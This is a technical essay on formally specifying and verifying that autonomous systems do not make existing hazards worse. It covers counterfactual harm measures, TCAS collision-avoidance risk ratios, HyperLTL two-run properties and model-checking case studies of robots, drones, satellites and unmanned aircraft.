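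The best available action is the strictest baseline. It suits a system with a duty to do as well as it can, but under it, every imperfect rescue is a failure. If a robot can carry nine people out of a burning building by one route and ten by another, taking the first route is a failure, even though the nine would have died without the robot. A robot that used to pass can also fail after being given a new tool, even if it behaves exactly as before, because it could now do better.

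Which action is best also depends on the information the robot has. Backing out is best while the valve's condition is unknown. If the valve turns out to be sound, closing it would have been better, with a 0.04 probability of injury instead of 0.06. If the valve turns out to be corroded, the probability of injury from closing it would have been 0.50. No single action is best in both cases, so if the baseline were chosen with hindsight, any action the robot took would fail the comparison in at least one of them.

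### Counterfactual harm

The comparisons so far are between overall probabilities. An injured person will instead want to know whether the injury would have happened anyway. The usual account of harm, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms somebody if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. For a finite set of possible outcomes, the harm done by action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

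h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y\*. The symbol ā stands for a default action, and Y_ā is the outcome that would have followed from it. U measures how well off the person is. The formula considers each outcome that the default might have led to, given what actually happened, and counts only those in which the person would have done better. To judge an action beforehand, one averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

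Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have the same survival rate:

- Treatment 1: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, since half of those it does not help recover by themselves.
- Treatment 2: 0.8.

Everyone who would have lived untreated also lives on treatment 1, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its expected benefit is also larger, at 0.4 compared with 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the improvement on the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. Comparing survival rates measures only this difference, so it can't distinguish treatment 1, which harms no one, from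 treatment 2, which kills some patients who would have lived without it.

Separating the two requires a causal model, which specifies how each outcome depends on the action and on background factors such as allergies. Survival rates alone give only a range for the harm. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a published model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, measuring harm against a dose of zero. Compared with the dose that most improved symptoms on average, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%.

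A system that looks only at outcomes can also fail to distinguish losses it causes from losses that would have happened anyway. In another of their examples, an assistant manages Alice's investment and could make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never makes that trade, however risk-averse it is, and cancels the investment if it is risk-averse enough. An assistant that penalises only harm compared with leaving the investment alone never cancels it.

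The formula gives no answer until the default action ā is specified, and Richens and colleagues regard that default as part of the question. If a passer-by with no duty of care does not treat a patient, and the patient dies, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by has done no harm in this sense. If a doctor omits a treatment that clinical guidelines require, the natural default is that treatment, so the omission harms the patient, even though the physical events may be identical. Similarly, the robot in the doorway does no harm by holding if the default is to hold, but it may well do harm if the default is to follow a rule that robots keep exits clear.

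### Preventing something worse

The formula gives an awkward answer when a harmful act prevents a more harmful one. In a case that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals $1 of Bob's $2. Bob raises the alarm, which stops Eve, who was about to steal both dollars. Bob would have ended up with nothing if Alice hadn't stolen from him, so by the formula she has done him no harm, although most people would say that she has.

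In a parallel case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice cannot reach Eve, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Many people would say that Alice did not harm him. Yet both cases have the same causal structure, in which Bob's best outcome is if nobody does anything to him, his worst is if Eve acts, and Alice's action leads to something in between. A formula that depends only on this structure must therefore give the same answer in both.

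Richens and colleagues respond by distinguishing total harm from direct harm. Total harm includes the effect of Alice's action on Eve, and is zero in both cases. Direct harm excludes that effect by comparing Bob's outcome with what it would have been if Alice had not acted and Eve had still held back. If his outcome is worth 2 when neither acts, 1 when Alice acts and 0 when Eve acts, the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1 in both cases. The researchers use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, reasoning that Alice shot Bob because of what Eve would otherwise do.

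That is a reasonable description of what people mean, but it uses the verdict to choose the measure, and an engineer has to choose the measure beforehand. If a robot knocks a worker over to keep him from walking into a flame, its action passes when judged by total harm but fails when judged by direct harm. Total harm is usually the better measure for a system meant to intervene in emergencies, since direct harm would rule out any rescue that causes a minor injury. Direct harm is more useful for limiting what a system may do to people based on its own predictions, which could be wrong.

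Richens and colleagues describe and answer criticisms of the formula by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. One objection is that the default is whatever people regard as proper conduct, so a standard treatment that unexpectedly hurts a patient would count as harmless. Richens and colleagues answer that they never assume the default is harmless, only that an action can't be worse than itself. If treatment 2 were the only one available, it might well be the right choice, but its expected harm would still be 0.1 compared with no treatment. The critics also object that nothing determines when to use direct harm. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers running a medical trial also have to choose a control group and decide which effects to include, and nobody thinks this makes trials meaningless.

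The critics' own definition, as Richens and colleagues describe it, uses a default level of well-being rather than a default action. An action harms a person if it causes an outcome below that level and another action could have led to a better one. The test for causation can hold some facts fixed as they actually were. Richens and colleagues object with an example in which an officer could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. The first sniper never fired, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore says that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

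Dropping the default action also brings back the problem with the best available action. In the example's model, 16% of patients would die on treatment 1 but survive on treatment 2, and another 16% would die on treatment 2 but survive on treatment 1. When harm is measured against every alternative, each treatment therefore counts as harmful because the other is available.

The story about the soldier is a good argument against the critics' definition, which also requires somebody to choose a default, though it is a default level rather than a default action. But Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and say that this is up to the person using the formula. For verification, that is acceptable as long as that person chooses before the check. A developer who could choose afterwards could pick whichever baseline the system beat.

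### An agent's own view of the harm it does

If a developer skipped the causal model and relied on a system that already avoids actions it expects to be harmful, someone would have to check what the system expects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an outside observer could learn about this from behaviour alone. It assumes that the agent acts on an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the results of each action in the setting where the observer watches the agent. Harm is again defined relative to a baseline action.

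They find that the agent's behaviour and its results narrow the expected harm to a range but do not determine its exact value. For example, an agent that believes treatment 2 works by the mechanism of treatment 1 would expect it to harm nobody, while an agent with the right mechanism would expect a harm of 0.1. Both would predict the same 80% survival rate. If they cared only about survival, they would also make the same choices, so watching them for longer would not reveal which agent had the right mechanism.

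The result is a theorem about idealised agents, so it doesn't depend on any particular software. It also makes the generous assumption that the observer sees the outcomes of every available action. Bellot and colleagues conclude that their results support work on designing agents' internal models and inferring what those models contain. In the doorway example, a long record of sensible choices would not establish that the robot's model is right about what happens to the worker when the robot stays put.

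### Replaying the encounter without TCAS

In aviation, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision threatens. The hazard already exists by the time TCAS gives advice. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers simulate the same encounter with and without TCAS. The baseline is the encounter without it, in which both aircraft fly as already planned. Simulation makes this comparison possible because it can repeat an encounter with everything else unchanged, which can't be done in real flight.

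Collisions are hard to estimate directly, so researchers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009), in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, sort them into three groups:

- **Resolved:** the near collision occurs without TCAS but not with it.
- **Unresolved:** it occurs both with and without TCAS.
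- **Induced:** it occurs with TCAS but not without it.

If the default action is to fly on without TCAS, an induced near collision is harm as Richens and colleagues define it, but an unresolved one is not, because it would have happened anyway.

The usual summary figure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. Near collisions with TCAS are the unresolved and induced ones, while those without it are the unresolved and resolved ones, so

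risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / (unresolved + resolved).

A ratio of 100% means that TCAS makes no difference overall, and lower is better.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used this method in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) to help the US Federal Aviation Administration assess a software update. The update was partly meant to improve how TCAS reverses its advice when an encounter deteriorates. Older versions had failed to reverse their advice before a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The researchers built a statistical model of encounters from nine months of US radar data, covering more than 24 million flight hours, and drew 500,000 encounters from it. Simulated pilots either followed the advice after five seconds or ignored it.

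The table gives their results when both aircraft carry TCAS, as percentages of the near collisions that would occur without it.

| Pilots | Version | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond | 7.0 | 1.30% | 0.31% | 1.61% |
| Both respond | 7.1 | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores the advice | 7.0 | 5.36% | 4.49% | 9.85% |
| One ignores the advice | 7.1 | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

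If both pilots respond, TCAS version 7.1 would prevent 9,872 of every 10,000 near collisions, leave 128 unresolved and induce 31 new ones. Those 31 mean it would fail a requirement that it never make any encounter worse, but rejecting it for that reason is hard to defend when it prevents so many others.

### Induced collisions behind a low ratio

The risk ratio is a useful measure of overall benefit, but it adds induced and unresolved cases together. For example, given 100 encounters that would end in near collisions without an avoidance system, one system might resolve 98 and induce none. Another might resolve all 100 but induce two among aircraft that would have passed safely. Both have a risk ratio of 2%, but the second system caused both of its remaining near collisions.

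The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the Lincoln Laboratory figures. If both pilots respond, induced cases make up about a fifth of the near collisions remaining with version 7.1. If one pilot ignores the advice, they make up 44%. In those encounters, the update reduced the risk ratio by 0.24 percentage points, and 0.22 of that came from fewer induced cases. The ratio alone would not show that the update mainly reduced harm that TCAS itself causes.

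Espindle and colleagues also compared version 7.1 directly with version 7.0, which shows the benefit of upgrading much more clearly than the change from 1.61% to 1.59% does. When both pilots respond, keeping the old version leads to 11.8 near collisions per billion flight hours that the new one would have prevented, while upgrading leads to 0.67 that the old one would have prevented. When one pilot ignores the advice, the figures are 187 and 6.3. The report's text gives this second difference as a factor of about 3.7, but its rates imply a factor of about 30. With either factor, the case for upgrading is strong, even though the new version makes a few encounters worse.

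The ratio also depends on which encounters are simulated. With an earlier model of European airspace, TCAS version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 2.0% when both pilots responded and 23.1% when one did not, compared with 1.61% and 9.85% in the US model. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to climbing and descending aircraft, which are more common in the European model and harder for TCAS to track. A low risk ratio in one airspace may therefore not hold in another.

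Billingsley and colleagues simulated encounters in which one aircraft with TCAS met two without it. Compared with one-on-one encounters, unresolved near collisions more than doubled and induced ones rose about fivefold. Some increase is expected because there are two aircraft to hit instead of one, but advice that avoids one aircraft can also send the pilot towards the other.

TCAS version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 13.33% in these encounters, far better than having no TCAS. The ratio would have been 71.77% if the system had responded to only one of the two other aircraft, so its logic for multiple aircraft reduced the risk substantially. The ratio would have been 2.72% if the system could have dealt with each aircraft separately, but that is an ideal rather than a fair test, because an aircraft cannot climb away from one intruder while descending away from another. Version 7.1 reduced the ratio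 only slightly, to 13.27%.

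## Stating the requirement for a model checker

The TCAS researchers used a sample of 500,000 encounters to estimate how often the advice makes an encounter worse. A sample can't show that an action never makes a hazard worse, because it may miss a bad case. A model checker can show this for a model, since it examines every run of the model. Engineers first have to write the requirement as a formula the tool accepts.

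### A formula for one run

The state before the action is the easiest baseline to write down, because a single run contains both of the levels to compare. Ordinary temporal logic states which facts hold in each state and can't directly compare a number in one state with a number in the next. Engineers can get round this by writing one statement for each level k:

G ((gas = k ∧ acts) → X (gas ≤ k))

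Here ∧ means "and", and "acts" is true in every state where the system makes a choice, including the choice to stay where it is. For k = 2, the statement means that whenever the gas is at 2 and the system acts, the gas is at most 2 one step later. The doorway needs four such statements for the gas and two for the exit, and the full requirement joins all six with ∧. A gas level that is already 2 does not violate this requirement, which removes the main problem with "always not bad".

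Some languages allow a shorter version. One is the Temporal Logic of Actions, which *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) used to check lane-change software. In this logic, a plain variable stands for its value in the old state and a primed variable for its value in the new one, so the four gas statements become acts → gas′ ≤ gas. This formula also works when the gas level is a real number and the levels can't all be listed.

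If the system acts at every step, the formula forbids any rise from one step to the next. Some repairs need more freedom than that. To allow it, engineers add a variable m to the model, which copies the gas level at the moment of decision and then keeps it. Two of the other readings of "does not worsen" are then easy to write:

- **No peak:** G (gas ≤ m)
- **End level:** G (finished → gas ≤ m)

In the repair with gas levels 2, 3, 1, 0, m must stay at 2 until the repair is finished. If the robot makes a new decision when the gas is at 3 and the model copies the level again, m becomes 3 and the robot may leave the gas at 3. Stored variables also enlarge the model. Storing both the gas level and the state of the exit could turn the doorway's 8 states into as many as 64.

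### Checking the doorway by hand

Engineers test each of the four actions in a separate check, using a controller that always chooses that action. Every run starts in (2,1), so the next gas level must be at most 2 and the next exit value at most 1.

| Action | Transition | Gas at most 2? | Exit at most 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | (2,1) → (2,1) | yes | yes |
| Back out | (2,1) → (2,0) | yes | yes |
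| Drive past, no spark | (2,1) → (2,0) | yes | yes |
| Drive past, spark | (2,1) → (3,0) | no | yes |
| Close the valve, sound | (2,1) → (1,0) | yes | yes |
| Close the valve, corroded | (2,1) → (3,0) | no | yes |

Holding and backing out both pass. Driving past and closing the valve both fail, and the model checker returns the same counterexample for each, (2,1), (3,0), (3,0), … The cause is a spark when driving past and a corroded valve when closing the valve. The formula ignores probabilities, so closing the valve would fail even if only one valve in a million were corroded.

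If engineers assume that the valve is sound, they can delete the last transition in the table, and closing the valve then passes the check. Dinh and Holvoet used assumptions this way in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, where they checked the software of an inspection drone. They first ran each check without assumptions, studied the counterexample, added an assumption that ruled it out, and repeated this until the property held.

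This procedure can make almost anything pass. Driving past the pipe, for example, passes on the assumption that the robot strikes no spark, which is what the check was supposed to prove. An assumption about the valve is more useful because somebody can inspect the valve before the robot touches it. The proof then applies only to valves that pass the inspection.

Now suppose the leak can grow to level 3 by itself during the step. Holding can lead to (3,1) and backing out to (3,0), so both now fail, although the robot did nothing to the gas. If a sound valve cuts off even the larger leak, closing a sound valve is the only action that passes. The formula now requires the robot to repair the leak, which is much more than it was meant to require.

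### Comparing two runs

A baseline other than the starting state requires a second run, in which the robot takes the baseline action and everything outside its control stays the same. With ∀ meaning "for every", and with gas₁ and gas₂ for the gas levels in runs π₁ and π₂, the requirement is:

∀π₁ ∀π₂: (same start ∧ π₁ takes the chosen action ∧ π₂ takes the baseline action ∧ G same events) → G (gas₁ ≤ gas₂ ∧ exit₁ ≤ exit₂)

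Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty, because it relates two or more runs. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the simple example of requiring a robot to take the shortest path, which can only be checked by comparing its path with others. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which extends ordinary temporal logic by naming several runs and marking each fact with the run it belongs to.

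HyperLTL was designed mainly for computer security. One HyperLTL formula requires that any two runs with the same public input produce the same public output, so that an observer can't learn anything about secret data. The hazard formula has the same structure, with "the same events" in place of "the same public input" and "no worse" in place of "the same public output". *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019) applies the logic to planning robot routes that are optimal, robust or private.

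With holding as the baseline, three events matter at the doorway: whether the leak grows, whether driving past would strike a spark, and whether the valve is corroded. Sparks affect only the result of driving past, and corrosion affects only the result of closing the valve, so four rows cover every result.

| Events | Hold (baseline) | Back out | Drive past | Close the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
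| Leak steady, no spark, valve sound | (2,1) | (2,0) | (2,0) | (1,0) |
| Leak steady, spark, valve corroded | (2,1) | (2,0) | (3,0) | (3,0) |
| Leak grows, no spark, valve sound | (3,1) | (3,0) | (3,0) | (1,0) |
| Leak grows, spark, valve corroded | (3,1) | (3,0) | (3,0) | (3,0) |

Backing out is no worse than holding in any row, so it passes even if the leak grows. Driving past and closing the valve both still fail because of the second row.

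The comparison needs the condition about events. Without it, the model checker could pair a run in which the leak grows with one in which it doesn't, and holding would count as worse than itself. It would be too weak to require only that, for every run with the chosen action, some baseline run is at least as bad. The baseline includes a run that reaches (3,1), the worst state in the model, so every action would pass, including driving past with a spark.

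### Copying the model

An ordinary model checker examines one run at a time, but engineers can use it for two runs by copying the model. They put both copies into a larger model in which each state is a pair of doorway states. The copies start in the same state and receive the same events at each step, but the first takes the chosen action and the second takes the baseline action. The two-run requirement then becomes an ordinary "always" property of the larger model:

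G (gas₁ ≤ gas₂ ∧ exit₁ ≤ exit₂)

This technique is called self-composition. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes the general form, which uses one copy of the system for each run in the formula and a monitor that detects violations. It works for any HyperLTL formula in which every run is introduced by "for every", and the tool MCHyper implements it.

A related technique, described in *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013), combines the old and new versions of a program into one and checks whether the new version fails a test that the old one passes. If both versions fail on the same input, the failure doesn't count against the new version, just as an existing hazard doesn't count against the robot if it would have been equally bad in the baseline.

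The main computational burden is the number of pairs. The doorway has 8 states and therefore 64 pairs, while a building with ten doorways has about a billion states and 10¹⁸ pairs. Many pairs never occur because the copies start in the same state and share the same events. For example, comparing driving past with holding reaches only 4 of the 64 pairs.

In theory, the computation required hardly changes. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) gives the same complexity for these formulas as for ordinary temporal logic, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the number of states. Squaring the number of states only doubles its logarithm. However, practical tools often store the states they have visited, so their memory use depends heavily on the number of pairs. Clarkson and colleagues considered their prototype impractical for real programs, though its algorithm used more resources than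 the theory requires.

Formulas that mix "for every run" with "there is a run" are even harder to check. Finkbeiner reports that one switch between the two raises the memory required from logarithmic to polynomial in the size of the model, and each further switch increases it exponentially. This is another reason to prefer the version that uses "for every" twice.

### When people react to the system

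"The same events" is easy to define for a leak or a corroded valve, but people respond to what the robot does. Suppose the worker heads for the exit when the robot backs out, and stays where she is when it holds. If her movements count as events, these two runs don't have the same events, so the formula never compares them. If the model instead lets her move in any way in either run, the formula compares runs in which she makes identical movements. She might walk towards a blocked exit in one run and a clear exit in the other, so the engineers learn little about how she would really behave.

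One solution is to treat something as an event only if the robot can't influence it, and to include the worker's reactions in the model. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) uses a similar restriction to work out whether one feature of a run caused another. It looks at the runs without the supposed cause whose system inputs are most similar to those of the original run. The effects of those inputs may differ.

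That works if engineers know how the worker reacts. If they don't, they can require her to follow the same strategy in both runs. A strategy is a rule for how she responds to each situation, so she may move differently in the two runs, but only because the robot did. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) includes a formula of this kind, which compares two plays of a game in which the opponent follows the same strategy. In *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) developed a related logic that can make agents share a strategy, and built a model checker for it.

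If the formula covers every possible strategy, it also covers absurd ones. For example, the worker might stay calm if the robot holds but light a cigarette if it backs out. Backing out would then fail the requirement, because the gas catches fire only in that run. The logic doesn't determine which reactions are plausible, so engineers have to decide.

The same step may also represent different moments in the two runs, because reaching the valve might take three steps and backing out only one. For a gas leak, the sensible solution is to give both copies a common clock. For systems whose events have no fixed timing, Clarkson and colleagues let runs pause and compare only pairs of runs whose relevant changes happen at the same positions.

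### Passing for the wrong reason

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out", because its results are only as accurate as the model and the requirement. A formula stating that the system does not worsen existing hazards can go wrong in at least four ways, all of which may look like successful verification.

The hazard may never arise in the model. If the gas never exceeds 1 in any run, the statements for levels 2 and 3 hold vacuously, and the check does not test how the robot handles a serious leak. Assumptions can also exclude cases from the check. Dinh and Holvoet's examples of assumptions include the drone starting on the ground in a landing zone and its communication link never failing completely. If a property depends on these assumptions, verifying it does not show that it holds for a drone that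 starts elsewhere or loses its link.

Engineers can detect this fault by running a check that should fail. For level 2, they have the model checker verify G ¬(gas = 2 ∧ acts), which means that the system never acts with the gas at 2. A counterexample confirms that the situation occurs in the model. If the property holds, the model is missing the situation that matters. The two-run formula needs a similar check that some pairs of runs share the same events. If the engineers mistakenly list "the robot leaves the doorway" as an event, no run in which the robot leaves can match one in which it holds its position, so backing out, driving past and closing the valve all pass.

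A scale can also be too short. Once the gas is at 3, the one-run formula can't fail, because there is no level 4. The same problem appears in the last row of the two-run table, where the leak grows to 3 in the baseline, so striking a spark seems to make no difference, even though a burning leak is worse than a large one. Adding a level 4 for fire fixes this, and driving past then fails in that row too. Engineers should check that the system never has to act at the top level of the scale, unless nothing worse is possible.

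The requirement may also rule out every action available to the robot. Its developers might remove every action that could violate the one-run formula. If the leak can grow and the valve may be corroded, this removes all four actions, so no transition leaves (2,1). Temporal logic formulas are usually evaluated over infinite runs, and none start from (2,1), so the formula holds there vacuously.

Finkbeiner's definition of a model rules this out by requiring every state to have a successor. A common way to meet that condition is to add a transition from the state back to itself, but in the doorway this would stop the leak as well as the robot, and the gas would stay at 2. It is better to check separately that at least one permitted action remains whenever the system has to choose. Under the two-run formula, the baseline action always remains available if the events fully determine the result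 of each action, because it is then never worse than itself.

Finally, a system can pass the non-worsening check without ever helping. The robot does this by holding when holding is the baseline. To prevent this, engineers can use a stricter baseline or add a requirement for progress. For the doorway, the property G (blocked → X clear) from the first section is enough, because backing out is the only action that satisfies both that property and the non-worsening check.

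Dinh and Holvoet included a progress requirement that their drone must eventually complete its inspection in normal circumstances. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot dealing with a leak also needs a limit on the number of steps. A progress requirement can also bring back the previous fault. If the robot cannot back out, it can clear the exit only by driving past or closing the valve, and both may make the leak worse. The requirement should therefore apply only when some permitted action can achieve progress.

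### What published studies have checked

Three studies of autonomous decision-making give an idea of what model checkers can handle. All three checked fixed requirements on one run at a time, and none checked a non-worsening property.

In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) studied three mobile robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse. The robots' software is written in vGOAL, a language for specifying the decisions of autonomous agents. Yang and Holvoet translated it automatically into models for two model checkers, NuSMV and Storm. The model includes failed actions, such as a movement error that crashes a robot's system. They checked that the robots always have safe battery levels and locations, and that at least one error-free run completes all the deliveries.

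As the number of deliveries per robot rose from one to three, the model grew from 1,799 states to 45,743, and the total time rose from less than two minutes to more than seven hours. Generating the largest model took almost seven hours, while checking it with NuSMV took only 24 minutes. Yang and Holvoet also developed a quicker search for errors, which split the three-delivery case into 11 smaller models and took about 25 minutes. Any error this search finds is also in the full system, but finding none doesn't prove the system correct. The study reports running times but not whether the robots met the requirements.

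The safety requirement has the "always safe" form, which works here because all three robots start with a safe battery level.

Selvaraj and colleagues checked software from Zenuity, a developer of automated-driving systems, that manages lane changes. The car must always change lanes to the side it indicates. Earlier work had found that it could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left. They translated the code by hand for three tools:

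- **Supremica**, which analyses systems of interacting state machines, explored 1,522,117 reachable states. It found a violation in less than a second and returned a counterexample with 43 events.
- **TLC**, a model checker for the Temporal Logic of Actions, also found a violation, with a counterexample of 5 steps.
- **SPARK**, a programming language with proof tools, could not prove the requirement. The researchers could not tell from this whether the code was wrong or the tools needed more information.

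The study is good evidence that model checkers can find dangerous errors in industrial software, but its requirement does not cover existing hazards. A car could indicate left, move left and still pull out in front of a faster vehicle. Checking that the car does not make a hazard worse would require a measure of danger, such as the braking forced on the vehicle behind, and a baseline, such as staying in the lane. It would also require a model of the surrounding traffic, which Selvaraj and colleagues considered unhelpful for checking this part of the software. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) avoids modelling the surroundings in detail by checking that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, though this does not guarantee the action's effects.

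Dinh and Holvoet's drone inspects electricity pylons. Its decision rule maps 221,184 possible combinations of inputs to 17 actions. They tried five model checkers on four requirements, such as never flying without permission, and allowed 20 minutes for each check. Only NuSMV and Alloy verified all four. NuSMV took less than a second for each and Alloy at most about four seconds, although Alloy checked only for counterexamples of up to 50 steps. The other three tools examine states individually and could not verify any of the requirements for the full decision rule.

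A second copy of the drone model would raise the number of combinations to as many as 49 billion. Tools that examine states individually would probably fail, since they already have trouble with one copy. NuSMV and Alloy use logical formulas to represent many states at once. Both ran quickly, so a two-run check might be feasible, but Dinh and Holvoet did not test this.

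## Hazards the system knows about and hazards it misses

A model checker works with the hazard levels in the model, which are correct by definition. A real robot has only its sensor readings and what its software infers from them, so it may drive past a gas leak without detecting it. It seems fair to hold a system responsible only for the hazards it knows about, but "known" can mean three things, and each leads to a different requirement.

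### Listed, believed or present

- **Listed:** the designers identified the hazard in advance. The requirement is that the system does not worsen any hazard on their list.
- **Believed:** the system's software currently represents the hazard as present. The requirement is that the system does not take an action it believes would worsen that hazard.
- **Present:** the hazard is really there, whether or not anyone has listed or detected it. The requirement is that the system does not worsen it.

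A robot can meet any of these requirements while failing another, as three variations on the doorway example show.

| What happens | Listed | Believed | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gas sensor is broken and reads 0 when the level is 2. The robot drives past and strikes a spark. | fails | passes | fails |
| There is no gas leak, but a spark ignites vapour from a drum of solvent that nobody listed or detected. | passes | passes | fails |
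| The robot wrongly believes that a sound valve is corroded, and closes it anyway. | passes | fails | passes |

In the last case nothing gets worse, but only by luck. The robot believed its action could start a fire and took it anyway, and it would presumably do the same if the valve really were corroded.

The formulas for a model checker cover only hazards that are both listed and present, because a model contains only what its designers put in. The requirement on beliefs needs a different kind of check.

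### Checking a program's beliefs

To check what a system believes, engineers need software whose beliefs they can inspect. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues describe such software in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. A control system handles continuous matters such as steering and thrust, while a separate program, called a rational agent, makes the high-level decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

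A belief is an entry in the agent's database, such as "the gas is high", and it can be false. The word is a metaphor and does not imply a human mind, as Webster, Cameron and colleagues point out in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. A plan consists of a trigger, some conditions and a list of things to do. In Gwendolen, the language the researchers used, a plan for the doorway robot might look like this:

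`+gas_high : {B exit_blocked, B clear_behind} ← back_out`

The robot backs out when it comes to believe that the gas level is high, provided it also believes that it is blocking the exit and has clear space behind it. Another component usually turns exact measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into simple facts for the agent, such as whether a thruster is broken.

The researchers check these programs with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker that runs the agent's actual code. The procedure has four steps:

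1. Engineers read the code to find every belief that a sensor reading or message could create. For the doorway robot, these might be that the gas is high, that the exit is blocked and that the valve looks corroded.
2. They replace the outside world with a generator that supplies these perceptions at random.
3. AJPF runs the program and, wherever the generator makes a random choice, goes back and explores every alternative. Three yes-or-no perceptions give eight combinations each time they can change.
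4. AJPF tests the property on every run.

The properties use ordinary temporal logic with some additions, including B p, which means the agent believes p. The procedure does not represent where the gas really is. The result is a guarantee about what the agent decides for any combination of perceptions, true or false.

### A satellite with a broken thruster

One case study by Dennis and colleagues concerns satellites in low Earth orbit. These are in contact with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so they have to deal with many faults on their own. Each satellite in the study has to take up a position in a formation. It has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one ruptures.

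The table shows three of the properties that AJPF verified for a satellite assigned to the middle of a line.

| Property | Faults the agent could perceive | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and movement succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. | None | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. | Any thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
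| If planning, movement and switching fuel lines all succeed, and no fault is beyond repair, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. | The x thruster only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

The researchers restricted the last property to one thruster because adding the conditions for the others made the check too large to build in a reasonable time.

The checks also revealed gaps in the agent's plans. For example, it could not properly handle a new thruster fault that occurred after it had abandoned the manoeuvre, or a thruster that broke again after a repair. Simulation and physical tests had missed these errors, which is good evidence that the method is useful in practice. However, none of the three properties covers whether the agent's response could make a fault worse.

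### Twenty-three properties for an unmanned aircraft

Webster and colleagues used AJPF to check an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft. They wrote 23 properties, based on the UK's Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does.

Properties 1 to 3 come from separate rules about avoiding other aircraft, but they share one formula. It requires the agent to eventually enter an emergency-avoidance phase whenever it believes an intruder aircraft is on a collision course. Unlike "always not bad", the formula applies to a hazard that already exists, but it guarantees only that the agent responds. The researchers assume that a separate route planner will find a safe way round. If the planner steered the aircraft towards a second intruder, as TCAS advice sometimes does, the formula would still hold.

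Seven other properties require the agent to keep requesting information from each of its subsystems, such as the fuel gauge and the detect-and-avoid sensor. An agent that satisfies them can't miss a hazard by never checking for it, but the properties set no deadline for the next check. They also don't guarantee that the information is correct, and the researchers assumed that the sensors were always accurate when verifying these properties.

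Property 23 requires the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, since an old reading could lead it to approve a route that needs more fuel than the aircraft has. The property failed at first because the agent received a fuel reading at three points in each flight but deleted the old one at only two of them. Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. AJPF found the violation in less than six minutes and took almost two hours to verify the corrected program.

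Property 22, that the aircraft never comes within 500 feet of another, was different because it involves a physical distance, so the researchers had to model the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft to check it. The formula requires that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe, and the model adds that belief exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet. The property held for a head-on encounter at every sensor range tested, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

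### Why "always believes not bad" also fails

Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety property, G ¬bad, with G B ¬bad, which means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They also describe this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which would be G ¬B bad. The two formulas differ when the agent has no belief either way. A robot without a gas sensor might satisfy G ¬B bad because it never believes there is a leak, but it would fail G B ¬bad because it has no belief that the air is clear.

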